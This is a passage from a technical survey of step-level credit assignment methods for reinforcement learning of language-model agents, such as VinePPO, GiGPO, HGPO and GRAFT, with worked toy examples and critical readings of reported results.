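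Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless chose hard labels, which were simpler to train on, and fitted a reward model to them. Training with its step scores raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for a reward model that scored only final answers. However, *SCOPE* (2025) reports that the step-scoring reward model scored only 31.5 out of 100 on a test of finding wrong steps, while one trained on human labels scored 56.5. The two were built from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, and a reward model trained on *SCOPE*'s own automatic labels scored 54.4.

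*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses no reward model. It replaces the predictions of PPO's usual critic with the average return of nine continuations from each reasoning step. It uses the continuations only to estimate values and trains the model on the original solutions. The gradient is unbiased even with one continuation per step ($K=1$), because each average has the right expected value and the continuations sampled before a step don't depend on the step taken.

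To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each position and treated their average as the truth. VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of it 70 to 90 percent of the time, while the critic's accuracy rose slowly to 65 percent. But VinePPO's average of nine continuations cannot fall within 0.05 of one half, since the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9, both off by 0.056. The high accuracy must therefore come mostly from positions where success or failure was nearly certain, which fits their finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Accurate estimates would be harder to get in an evenly matched game.

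### How many continuations does a move need?

Suppose two moves lead to win chances near one half that differ by 0.15. Each continuation is a win or a loss, with a variance of about 0.25. With $n$ continuations after each move, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For 0.15 to equal two standard errors, the program needs

$$n=\frac{0.5}{0.075^2}\approx 89$$

continuations from each move, or 178 in all. A difference of 0.05 would take 800 from each. With only nine from each, the worse move comes out ahead in nearly one comparison in five, and the two tie about 15 percent of the time.

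Training can still use such noisy credit because no single update has to settle the comparison. With nine continuations from the start and nine after B, B's credit averages −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.23, half the 0.46 of trajectory-level credit. About 20 games that begin with B then reduce the standard error to 0.05, compared with 84 for trajectory-level credit. With one continuation from each position, the standard deviation is 0.68, which is worse than trajectory-level credit, and in this example the method needs at least three to do better. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried one, three and nine continuations and found that accuracy rose with the number, though even small numbers worked well.

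In a game of 20 turns, playing nine continuations from every position means playing 180 continuations. Each covers half a game on average, so crediting one game this way takes as much extra play as 90 full games. In balanced positions, the continuations reduce the variance of a move's credit from about 0.25 to 0.06. Playing 90 more games with trajectory-level credit instead would reduce the variance of the average update about 90 times, so when the game stays balanced, continuations are the less efficient use of play.

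Continuations from the middle of the game work better when most positions are already decided. All continuations from a decided position reach the same outcome, so routine moves there get zero credit, whereas trajectory-level credit keeps adding noise. Continuations also make more sense when generating text takes little compute compared with training on it, or when suitable tasks are scarce.

VinePPO's training steps took up to twice as long as PPO's with a seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. It also beat GRPO and RLOO when Kazemnejad and colleagues trained each method on the same number of solutions. They did not equalize the total amount of text generated, so this comparison is good evidence that VinePPO assigns credit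 better but weak evidence that it uses computing time better.

For a group of $N$ trajectories with $T$ turns each, Yao and colleagues put the cost of resampling at every position at order $N^2T$. Eight games of 20 turns need 8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 extra continuations. (MT-GRPO's count grows exponentially with the number of turns.)

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of continuations needed to label a solution by searching for the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. With eight continuations per test, a 16-step solution takes about 32 continuations, compared with 128 if every step is tested. The search relies on a wrong solution staying wrong. In a game, the opponent may make a mistake that offsets the model's, so there may be no single point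 after which every continuation fails.

### Trees of games with shared beginnings

Several trajectories can share a beginning, which saves play and provides a comparison at the point where they part. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, sample several answers after each piece of reasoning and credit the reasoning with their average result. The noise in that credit falls in proportion to the number of answers. Sampling more pieces of reasoning with one answer each improves the baseline but leaves the luck of the single answer in each credit. (The update still becomes less noisy, because it averages over more pieces.)

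In training on mathematics, using four pieces of reasoning with four answers each took 133 seconds per step, while using sixteen pieces with one answer each took 225 seconds. The first arrangement also led to a higher score on school problems, 70.6 percent compared with 65.1 percent.

For agents, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, branch between whole turns. Their method, Tree-GRPO, starts $M$ trees with one full trajectory each, then picks $N$ random turns in each tree and plays on from them. Repeating the picking and playing $L$ times yields $M(LN+1)$ trajectories. A branch requires generating half a trajectory on average, so with $M=N=2$ and $L=1$, six trajectories take as much generation as four separate ones. Tree-GRPO compares each result with the others in its tree and with those in all the trees, then adds the two advantages.

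On questions that require several searches, a three-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 31.8. With the same budget, training on the six trajectories scored 33.8 using only the comparison across trees, and 36.8 after adding the comparison within trees. Two of the five points gained over GRPO therefore came from having more trajectories. Using only the within-tree comparison made training collapse with three trajectories per tree, but worked with seven. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the full method beat GRPO by only 1.4 points.

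*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) provides a cleaner test of whether better credit estimates help. It enlarged the tree to 15 trajectories but trained on a random eight of them, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Pass rates still rose on three benchmarks, which suggests that the more accurate estimates helped.

TEMPO, from Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, needs no extra play. It takes an ordinary group of six responses, merges the beginnings that match token for token, and values each shared beginning by the average result of the responses that contain it. The credit for token $t$ of response $i$ is

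$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{(R_i-\bar R)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose three of six A/B games begin with A and three with B, and two of the A games and one of the B games are wins. The group average is 0.5, and the values after A and B are 2/3 and 1/3. Before the division by $\sigma$, B's credit falls from +0.50 to +0.33 in its one win and from −0.50 to −0.67 in each loss. Its total over the three games falls from −0.5 to −1, and A's rises from +0.5 to +1.

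TEMPO only doubles the update for the first move. Identical tokens after identical text have the same gradient, so on a first pass, before any clipping, only their total credit matters, and averaging results among them doesn't change that total. At later shared beginnings, the added term provides a better baseline but also adds extra weight. Much of TEMPO's gain may therefore come from emphasizing the tokens where responses diverge.

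Tran and colleagues report that TEMPO scored 91.0 percent on competition mathematics with a four-billion-parameter model, compared with 87.6 percent for GRPO. With a smaller model, TEMPO's lead was 4.6 points in the main comparison but only about 0.5 to 2 points when they varied the group size. TEMPO also has little usable information when responses start with different wording, as long agent turns often do.

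Other methods choose which positions to continue from. TreePO reuses stored computation for shared beginnings, which reduces the computation needed for generation by up to 43 percent, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) expands informative branches more often. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) extends promising trajectories and stops poor ones early, with gains of up to 5.0 points on software repair. It also warns that keeping only the best-scoring action at each turn can make the sampled games differ from those the current policy would play. In the A/B game, always continuing with C would give the position after A a value of 0.9, although the current policy wins only 60 percent of games from there.

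### What does a replay identify?

Zhang proves that, under certain conditions, the average difference in results between replays of two actions is an unbiased estimate of how much better one action is than the other. The program must restore the same state before each action, and both actions must be possible there. Everything afterwards must follow the same declared rules for who plays on, for how long, how chance enters and how the game is scored.

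The measured worth of a turn depends on which policy plays the rest of the game. If the current policy continues, A beats B by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If an expert who always chooses C takes over, the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Each difference is correct for the policy that continues. Math-Shepherd's labels thus describe the chances of success for the model that completed the solutions, which was not the model in training. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) studies the same mismatch in agents, where one model selects a correction and another has to continue from it.

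Zhang's second result is that a text record alone may not even determine whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden coin is heads or tails with equal probability. The player makes move 1 on heads and move 0 on tails, and wins every recorded game. The record shows the moves and the wins but not the coin. Two different worlds could produce it:

| Coin | Move played | Result | Other move, first world | Other move, second world |
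|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | Win | Loss | Win |
| Tails | 0 | Win | Win | Loss |

In the first world, move 1 always wins and move 0 wins half the time, so move 1 is better by ½. In the second, move 0 always wins and move 1 is worse by ½. We could not tell the two worlds apart from any number of recorded games, but restoring the position, including the coin, and trying the other move would immediately show which world we are in.

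The example works because the move depends on something missing from the record. This can happen if an agent reads a tool result or a stored note that the log omits. If the record contains everything the model read, the model chooses between two moves after the same text by a random draw that hidden facts cannot influence. An opponent's cards then add noise to the results but do not bias the comparison.

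### Restoring the text, the cards and the opponent

When a model is partway through a mathematics problem, feeding the text so far back into it does not quite restore its internal state, because inference software rounds its calculations differently depending on how it groups requests. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect at tokens where an alternative had nearly the same probability. The study ran four continuations from the original token and four from the alternative, and took the difference in success rate as the token's credit.

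Feeding the text back changed whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero in 33.8 percent of cases, counting only tokens with a nonzero estimate in at least one run. Repeating the run from the stored internal state did so in 15.1 percent. Few of these changes were between positive and negative, and the average error was indistinguishable from zero, so training that averages many credits should suffer little. Methods that pick out the few most important tokens are more affected, because noise changes which tokens they pick. Software with consistent rounding removed the discrepancy.

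Restoring the world outside the text is a bigger problem. Feeding an agent its earlier transcript does not bring back a file it has since deleted. In the simulated environments of *Repairs for Whom?*, replaying everything up to a given point restores the environment's state exactly, but doing the same on a live website may not.

The program also cannot change one turn and keep the rest of the old record. *The Replay Gap* (2026) switched agents to a different model early in a task. The next action differed in 74 to 77 percent of branches, compared with 35 and 6 percent in the two sets of controls without a switch. For 92 to 97 percent of later decisions, the old record did not match the agent's actual situation.

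The program can soundly handle hidden cards either by recording and restoring them or by drawing them afresh from their distribution given the record. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes both options for hidden variables in general. The second option is easy to get wrong. Suppose a Kuhn poker player holds the middle card and faces a bet from an opponent who bets three times as often with the high card as with the low one. Given the bet, the opponent has the high card with probability ¾. Calling wins two chips against the low card and loses two against the high one, so it loses one chip on average, the same as folding.

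If the program redeals the unseen card at even odds, calling appears to break even and to be one chip better than folding. Restoring the actual card avoids this bias. Calling is then one chip worse than folding in three deals out of four and three chips better in the other, so the average difference is zero. But the credit for any single deal still depends on a card the player couldn't see.

The opponent must stay fixed too. Suppose the program estimates the value of the start of the A/B game at 0.45, and the opponent then learns the reply that cuts the program's win rate after A–C from 90 to 50 percent. The position after A is now worth 0.4. Subtracting the old value from the new one gives A a credit of −0.05, although A is the better move against either version of the opponent. In self-play, both values must therefore come from continuations played against the same saved copy of the model.

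### Replacing one message

Chen and colleagues apply replay to teams of language models that pass messages to one another. Their method, C3, returns to the point where one agent wrote a message, samples alternatives from the same policy in the same context, and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the other alternatives. This credit estimates the advantage because it compares the message with what the agent would typically have written.

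CCPO, another method from 2026, instead compares a message with an empty one. This measures what the message adds over silence, so a mediocre message may score well. Chen and colleagues call the difference a bias that more rollouts cannot remove. But the difference is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it does not change their ranking and, like any baseline, cancels in the average update. It matters when developers compare credit between agents.

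With two agents, one planning and one solving a mathematics problem, rankings based on four continuations per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking that used 16. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while rankings from a critic trained on the same rollouts had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference. Chen and colleagues call the credit exact, meaning unbiased, but it can still be very noisy. When they split four continuations into halves and compared the resulting rankings of the first message's alternatives, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 in a chain of ten.

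The main reason is that the first message in the long chain hardly affected the result. The variance between the alternatives' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003, while the noise roughly doubled. By the formula Chen and colleagues use, matching the two-agent reliability would take roughly a hundred continuations in each half instead of two.

C3 split its eight training rollouts per problem into two plans with four solutions each. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the two-agent team trained with C3 averaged 82.8 percent on competition mathematics over five runs, compared with 74.5 percent for trajectory-level credit and 69.3 percent for a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one run per method, the average over four benchmarks rose by 2.26 points with C3 and 1.17 points with the critic.

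## Can positions that recur across games replace extra rollouts?

Continuation rollouts take a lot of compute because the program must play new games from every position it evaluates. The recorded games may already contain some of these continuations. If three of eight recorded games passed through the same position, the program has three continuations from it and can compare what followed each move.

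Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) built GiGPO on this idea in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. They tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### Comparing moves made in the same position

GiGPO plays a group of games from one start, eight in these experiments, and gives each step the sum of two credits:

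$$A_{i,t}=\underbrace{\frac{R_i-\bar R}{F}}_{A^E}+\omega\,\underbrace{\frac{Z_{i,t}-\bar Z(s_{i,t})}{F_s}}_{A^S}$$

The first credit, $A^E$, compares whole trajectories, as in GRPO. The second, $A^S$, takes the discounted return $Z_{i,t}$ from step $t$ onwards and subtracts $\bar Z(s_{i,t})$, the average discounted return over all recorded visits to the same position, in any trajectory and at any step. The divisors are either standard deviations or 1. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 and the discount factor to 0.95.

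In an example of eight A/B games, with no discounting and both divisors set to 1, four games begin with A and two of those are won. The other four begin with B and one is won. The average result is 0.375 overall, 0.5 after A and 0.25 after B.

| Games | $A^E$, both moves | $A^S$, second move |
|---|---|---|
| Two A–C wins | +0.625 | +0.50 |
| Two A–D losses | −0.375 | −0.50 |
| One B–C win | +0.625 | +0.75 |
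| One B–C loss, two B–D losses | −0.375 | −0.25 |

At the second move, $A^S$ sensibly gives more credit for a win from the poor position than for one from the good position. At the first move it adds nothing new, because all eight games share the starting position and so $A^S$ equals $A^E$. B gets +0.625 from each in the one game it won.

In this setting, the two credits add up to $2\big(R_i-\tfrac12(\bar R+\bar Z(s))\big)$, which is twice the difference between the final result and a baseline halfway between the two averages. GiGPO therefore improves the baseline, but each move's credit still includes all the luck that came after it.

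Discounting separates some moves. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a shopper clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. Another shopper moves on to the next page and fails. If the successful shopper buys right after the second click, the returns from the results page are 0.86 for the wrong click, 0.95 for the right one and 0 for moving on. Subtracting their average from each gives +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The order is correct, but the wrong click still gets positive credit, and only the discount puts it below the right one.

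This example also shows a small flaw in the baseline. The wrong click led back to the same page, so the average includes a return that the click itself helped produce. Loops like this introduce some bias into the gradient.

Feng and colleagues report that removing either credit lowered success rates substantially, and that removing $A^S$ hurt most on harder tasks. Later results from HGPO, described below, cast doubt on the need for $A^E$. In those results, an agent trained only by comparing moves made from the same position succeeded on 90.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.2 percent for GiGPO with both credits.

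### How often do positions recur?

In GiGPO's ALFWorld runs, over 65 percent of distinct positions occurred more than once in a group of eight games. Early in training, much of this repetition came from stuck agents. At iteration 10, 16.2 percent of positions had 10 to 49 visits, and 5.6 percent had 50 or more, an average of at least six visits per game. By iteration 75, these shares had fallen to 12.1 and 3.1 percent, and by iteration 140 most positions had six to eight visits, about one per game.

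Comparing repeated visits to a position within one trajectory is little help in judging which move was better, since the visits share a final result and differ only in the discount. Yao and colleagues counted how many different trajectories contribute to each step's comparison and found that, under GiGPO's grouping, up to 60 percent of steps drew on only one. Recurrence therefore overstates how much useful comparison there is.

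Even a position that all eight games pass through supplies only eight continuations, and the program can't generate more where a decision is close. But the comparison adds little time. Grouping the positions and computing the credits took 0.54 seconds per iteration, or 0.15 percent of the roughly 363 seconds that everything else took. The paper gives the figure as less than 0.002 percent, apparently a fraction printed as a percentage.

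### Positions seen only once

If a position is visited only once, the average return there equals that visit's return, so $A^S$ is zero. With $n$ visits from different trajectories, including each return in the average it is compared with scales its credit by $(n-1)/n$, as in GRPO. Rarely visited positions therefore count for less in the update and also have noisier averages.

*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 to 36 percent of steps in ALFWorld were in positions seen once. This is hard to reconcile with HGPO's figure of about 3 percent. The larger figure probably counts positions instead of steps. A position visited eight times contributes eight steps, so positions seen once can make up a third of all positions but only a small share of the steps.

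Their method, ProxMO, replaces exact matching with a weighted average over similar positions:

$$B_{i,t}=\sum_j w_{ij}Z_{j,t},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_{i,t},s_{j,t})/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_{i,t},s_{k,t})/\tau)}$$

The step's credit is its return minus $B_{i,t}$. The similarity "sim" runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many words two descriptions share, with rare words counting for more. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the weights favour close matches.

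The sum includes the trajectory's own return, which has a similarity of 1. If the other seven positions each have a similarity of 0.5, that return gets about 95 percent of the weight, and the credit shrinks to 4.5 percent of the difference between it and the average of the other returns. At a similarity of 0.8, the credit is 49 percent of that difference. So ProxMO helps when near-duplicates exist, but a position with no close match still gets almost no credit from the comparison.

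Shared words are also a poor measure of how similar two positions are in many games. A word count ignores order, so two tic-tac-toe boards written as rows of marks could look identical if they have the same number of crosses and noughts. A baseline built this way would leave the average gradient unchanged, but it would not distinguish a won position from a lost one with the same counts.

ProxMO also scales trajectory-level credit by difficulty, giving more credit for wins on hard tasks and less blame for losses on easy ones. When Fang and colleagues removed either the difficulty scaling or the similarity weighting, performance fell on every type of household task, and it fell more without the similarity weighting. But at their chosen settings, the difficulty scaling changes a trajectory's credit by at most 2.3 percent, and a win on a task with a 25 percent success rate gains less than 1 percent.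 Such a small adjustment is unlikely to have a visible effect, so part of the measured drop is probably variation between runs.

### The same screen after different histories

Identical observations can also come from different situations. ALFWorld's description of a table lists the objects on it but not what the agent is carrying, so an agent holding the mug it needs may see the same text as one that hasn't found it yet.

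HGPO, from He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, deals with this by comparing each step within several nested groups. Group 0 contains all visits to the same position, group 1 only those where the previous position also matched, and so on up to $K$ earlier positions. The final credit is a weighted sum:

$$A^H=\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_kA_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)^\alpha}$$

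With $K=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the groups with the most shared history get the most weight. Those groups are also the smallest. In ALFWorld, 97 percent of steps shared their current position with another step, 75 percent also shared the previous position, and 52 percent shared the previous two. The figure for four previous positions was 19 percent in ALFWorld and 9 percent in WebShop.

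He et al. say that mixing histories severely biases the advantage estimates. They are right about credit error, but the baseline's error cancels in the average update. Dividing by each group's standard deviation can still bias the update, as can loops back to the same position. HGPO can mainly reduce noise.

Their proof of a better trade-off between bias and variance overstates this benefit. It adds the variances of the separate credits as if the credits were uncorrelated, but all of them contain the same return. If all the groups were identical, the formula with equal weights and $K=2$ would cut the variance to a third, even though the credit would be unchanged.

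The ablation used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and $K$ also set the number of earlier steps in the model's input. Scores are success rates in percent, and the ALFWorld tasks are of the kind used in training.

| Version | ALFWorld, $K=2$ | ALFWorld, $K=4$ | WebShop, $K=2$ | WebShop, $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HGPO | 92.8 | 94.9 | 71.5 | 78.1 |
| Current position only | 90.9 | 91.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
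| Equal weights | 94.3 | 92.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| Trajectory-level credit added | 88.2 | 91.3 | 76.8 | 73.5 |

With four earlier steps, the full method did best on both tasks. With two earlier steps, it came last of the four versions in WebShop, where standard deviations between seeds ranged from 1.5 to 4.2 points. He and colleagues also tried training only on steps whose whole visible history matched, but this failed.

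Hidden differences do more damage when a program averages the results for each move and compares the averages. Suppose a screen appears equally often early and late in a task, and the model can make move X or move Y. Either move succeeds 80 percent of the time on late visits and 20 percent of the time on early ones. If the model plays X on three quarters of late visits and one quarter of early ones, X succeeds 65 percent of the time overall and Y 35 percent. A program that rewards X on every visit because of this gap has a biased gradient, and playing more games won't remove the bias.

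Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare moves in this way in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, which gives them a stronger reason to match contexts. Their method, MCGPO, treats two visits as comparable only if the position and the progress on the task both match. Code determines the progress, such as whether the agent has already found and moved the object it needs. If no exact match has evidence for both moves, MCGPO tries a coarser description of the position but still requires the same progress.

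The program splits the eight trajectories into two halves. It picks a pair of different moves from one half and uses the other half to decide which is better, so a move's own lucky result can't count in its favour. If $\hat p_a$ and $\hat p_b$ are the success rates of the two moves in the other half, and $n$ is the number of trajectories behind the less frequent one, the pair gets the weight

$$c=|\hat p_a-\hat p_b|\;\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\;q$$

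where $\kappa$ reduces the weight when evidence is thin and $q$ depends on whether the match was exact or coarse. An added loss then pushes the model to raise the probability of the better response relative to the other. The rest of the training comes from GraphGPO, a method that credits steps by how close they come to a recorded success.

Comparable pairs were rare. Over three WebShop runs totaling 750 updates, MCGPO found 1,990 usable pairs, 91 percent of them through coarse matching. In 78 percent of the pairs, the evidence for at least one move came from a single trajectory. The preferences still had some predictive value. In 1,093 pairs, the preferred move came from a successful trajectory and the other from a failed one, while the reverse was true in 124. In the remaining 773, both trajectories had the same result.

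An ablation with a four-billion-parameter model and three seeds per version separates the two safeguards:

| Evidence for each preference | Weighted by evidence | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the other half | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| From the same half | 79.8 | 78.1 |

GraphGPO without preferences scored 78.2, so the preferences added nothing once both safeguards were gone. Scores varied by about 3.5 points across seeds, but each safeguard helped in all three. In another test, matching on position but not progress lowered scores by 4.0 to 9.9 points. Since the full method never gained more than 5.2 points over GraphGPO in the main experiments, preferences from badly matched positions can apparently be worse than no preferences.

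The WebShop version needs progress information from the program that scores purchases, including which attributes, options and prices already match the request. Many tasks can't provide this information. It comes from a rule rather than a reward model, but someone has to write such a rule for each new task.

### How much should a small group count?

AdaStep, from Wang and colleagues, keeps GiGPO's two credits but replaces the fixed weight $\omega$ with a separate weight for each position. The best weight $w^*$ is the one that brings $wA^S$ closest, in average squared distance, to the true advantage $A^*$:

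$$w^*(s)=\frac{\mathbb E[A^S A^*\mid s]}{\mathbb E[(A^S)^2\mid s]}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid s)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid s)}$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return after each move, and the second equality holds if visits are independent. The numerator is the variation from the choice of move, and the denominator adds the variation from chance after the move. In the A/B game, the weight is 0.0225/0.2475 = 0.09 at the start, 0.375 after A and 0.19 after B.

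At the start, this weight reduces the average squared error of $A^S$ from 0.225 to 0.0205. Giving every move zero credit would reduce it to 0.0225, so nearly all of the improvement comes from making the credit small. Within one position, the weight shrinks signal and noise equally, so its real effect is to shift the update towards positions where the choice of move matters more. The trajectory-level credit stays at full strength, so B still gets about +0.60 after a lucky win.

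AdaStep moderates some extreme credits. One household task requires a cooled pot. On four visits to the same position, the agent cleaned the pot, which doesn't cool it, but one of those trajectories later succeeded anyway. GiGPO credited the cleaning with +4.13 in that trajectory and −0.74 in the other three, while AdaStep gave +0.86 and −0.56. GiGPO credited the WebShop click with +3.33 in a short successful trajectory and −1.51 in a long one, while AdaStep gave +1.07 and +0.35.

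The weight is hard to estimate from a few visits. The program must play the same move more than once in the same position to separate the move's effect from luck. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 9.4 points over GiGPO.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, use groups of matching positions for another purpose. Their method takes its credit from GiGPO but also looks for steps where the model was unusually sure or unsure. It measures the entropy $H$ of each response, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and compares it with other visits to the same position:

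$$H_n=\frac{H-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation for that position. This keeps a step from standing out merely because its position offers many reasonable moves. Steps with extreme values of $H_n$ tended to have below-average returns for their position, and at those steps the model paid less attention to the goal and the history. STAPO therefore adds a reward there for responses that depend on the goal and history, together with a penalty that limits drift when both are hidden.

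Small groups limit this method too. Among $n$ visits, no value can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. If $H_n$ is roughly normally distributed, STAPO's cutoff is about 2.7 standard deviations, which requires at least nine visits. With eight trajectories, nine visits are possible only if at least one trajectory returns to the position, so the test would mostly find steps at positions where agents loop.

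### GRAFT: passing values back through a graph

GiGPO credits a move with everything that happened afterwards in the same trajectory. GRAFT, from Yao and colleagues, instead credits a move based on how good the next position is, as estimated from all the trajectories. It merges the trajectories into one graph, with a node for each distinct position and an arrow for each recorded move.

The program gives each final position its result, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and works backwards. If trajectories made $n_u$ recorded moves from position $u$, its value is the discounted average value of the positions they led to:

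$$V(u)=\frac{\gamma}{n_u}\sum_{u\to v}V(v)$$

This is the Bellman equation, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. Because agents can return to earlier positions, the program repeats the calculation until the values settle, which they must do if $\gamma$ is below 1 (it is 0.99 here). The credit for a move is then the change in value:

$$A_t=\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Without discounting, the eight A/B games give values of 0.375 at the start, 0.5 after A and 0.25 after B. B now gets a credit of −0.125 in all four of its games, including the win. If four games begin with each move, this lowers the average squared error of the first move's credit from about 0.20 to 0.03. The values are still rough, since B gets a higher value than A in about one such group in ten, and the two tie in nearly one in five.

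The lower credit error does not necessarily make learning faster. B's total credit over its four games is −0.5 with both GRAFT and trajectory-level credit (0.625 − 3 × 0.375 for the latter). If the model writes the same text each time it plays B, the two updates are identical, as they were for TEMPO's shared beginnings. If the reasoning before the move varies, GRAFT at least stops rewarding one explanation over another because of luck later in the game.

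Recurring positions substantially reduce the need for extra rollouts when different routes lead to them. Suppose two orders of moves reach the same tic-tac-toe board, and four games use each. Trajectory-level credit gives more credit to whichever order happened to win more often. GRAFT estimates the board's value from all eight games and gives both orders the same credit, provided they started from the same position and took the same number of moves. In Yao and colleagues' runs, up to 60 percent of steps had values based on only one trajectory, and this sharing cut that to 20 percent.

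GraphGPO also uses a graph but values a position by the length of the shortest recorded path to success. In the A/B game, the positions after A and B are both one move from a win, so once each has produced a win, GraphGPO values them equally. GRAFT values a position by how often it leads to success, so it can assign the two positions different values.

Even GRAFT can't evaluate a move if it is the only one recorded from its position. The Bellman equation sets that position's value equal to the discounted value of the next position, so the move's credit is zero. More generally, the credits of all recorded moves from a position add up to zero, except where one trajectory ended at a position that others passed through.

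This has an odd consequence for an extension called Graph GAE. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) normally adds later changes in value along the actual trajectory, to rely less on any one estimate. Graph GAE adds the average credit of all recorded moves reachable in one more step, two more steps and so on. Those averages are zero for the reason just given, so as written the extension should change almost nothing. It could matter if the code counts repeated moves only once. The ablation, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three seeds, fits this reading:

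| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in value, normalized | 96.1 ± 1.1 | 80.7 ± 1.7 |
| The same without normalization | 71.3 ± 2.9 | 72.9 ± 1.5 |
| Normalized, with one probability ratio per response | 96.9 ± 1.1 | 81.3 ± 1.3 |
| Normalized, with Graph GAE | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 81.7 ± 0.8 |
| Full GRAFT | 97.4 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 1.0 |

Only normalization makes a clear difference. GRAFT divides each credit by the standard deviation of the credits at that position, so a choice that changes the chance of success by one percentage point can count as much as one that changes it by fifty. Yao and colleagues justify GRAFT on the grounds that it matches the definition of advantage, but the version without normalization, which matches that definition most closely, scored 25 points lower on ALFWorld. Perhaps the raw changes in value were too small for the learning settings used.

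According to the first proposition in the GRAFT paper, GRAFT's credit has no more average squared error than GiGPO's or GRPO's. The proof assumes that every move has a fixed outcome and uses the true value of each position. Under those assumptions, the change in value equals the advantage, so the error is zero by definition. In practice, GRAFT estimates values from about eight trajectories, and in a game against an opponent, the next position also depends on the opponent's reply.

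A second proposition applies to estimated values only if GRAFT's error plus the error in the other methods' baselines is no larger than the typical spread of returns after a move. Checking this condition requires knowing the true values, and it is plausible only where many trajectories cross. Neither proposition covers the normalized credit that GRAFT trains on.

### Merging two positions that differ

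Every method here depends on deciding which positions count as the same. Suppose a program can't distinguish the positions after A and B in the A/B game, perhaps because it looks only at part of the screen. Their values are 0.6 and 0.3, but the program assigns both the average, 0.45.

When 0.45 is the baseline for the second move, the errors it introduces cancel on average. Trajectory-level credit uses the same baseline.

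As a bootstrapped value for the first move, 0.45 removes the signal altogether:

$$A(\text{A})=0.45-0.45=0,\qquad A(\text{B})=0.45-0.45=0$$

More games make the estimate of 0.45 more precise but leave both credits at zero. The learner can still discover that C is better than D, because those moves lead to different results. If it then always plays C but keeps choosing A and B equally often, it wins 70 percent of games, whereas always playing A and then C would win 90 percent.

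Merging positions can also create false credit. In ALFWorld, an invalid command changes nothing, and the game replies "Nothing happens" wherever the agent is. A program that identifies positions by the latest reply alone will merge all these moments and give them the same value. If that value is 0.5, an agent in a position worth 0.1 would gain 0.4 by typing an invalid command, and an agent in a position worth 0.9 would lose 0.4.

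GiGPO is safer in this respect because it uses the merged average only as a baseline and keeps each trajectory's actual result. A matching mistake therefore doesn't hide the difference between A and B, though GiGPO's credit is noisier than GRAFT's.

### Conversations rarely repeat

In an open-ended conversation, the position is everything said so far, and two conversations are unlikely to match word for word after the first exchange. GiGPO's second credit is therefore zero at almost every position, and the method reduces to GRPO, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Matching only the last few messages would find more repeats but would also group positions with different histories.

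The nearest test is Yao and colleagues' experiment with agents that answer questions by searching. These agents see their whole history, so the program converts each state into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges states whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9. GRAFT scored 3.1 points higher than GiGPO with a three-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points higher with a seven-billion-parameter model. But these tasks have two advantages over open conversation. They last at most four turns, and attempts at the same question tend to bring up the same facts.

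GRAFT's reliance on embeddings is also risky because an embedding may place replies with opposite meanings close together. For example, "Yes, I'd accept that price" and "No, I wouldn't accept that price" share a topic and most of their words. If the program merges them, the offer that led to the "yes" gets the same credit as the one that led to the "no".

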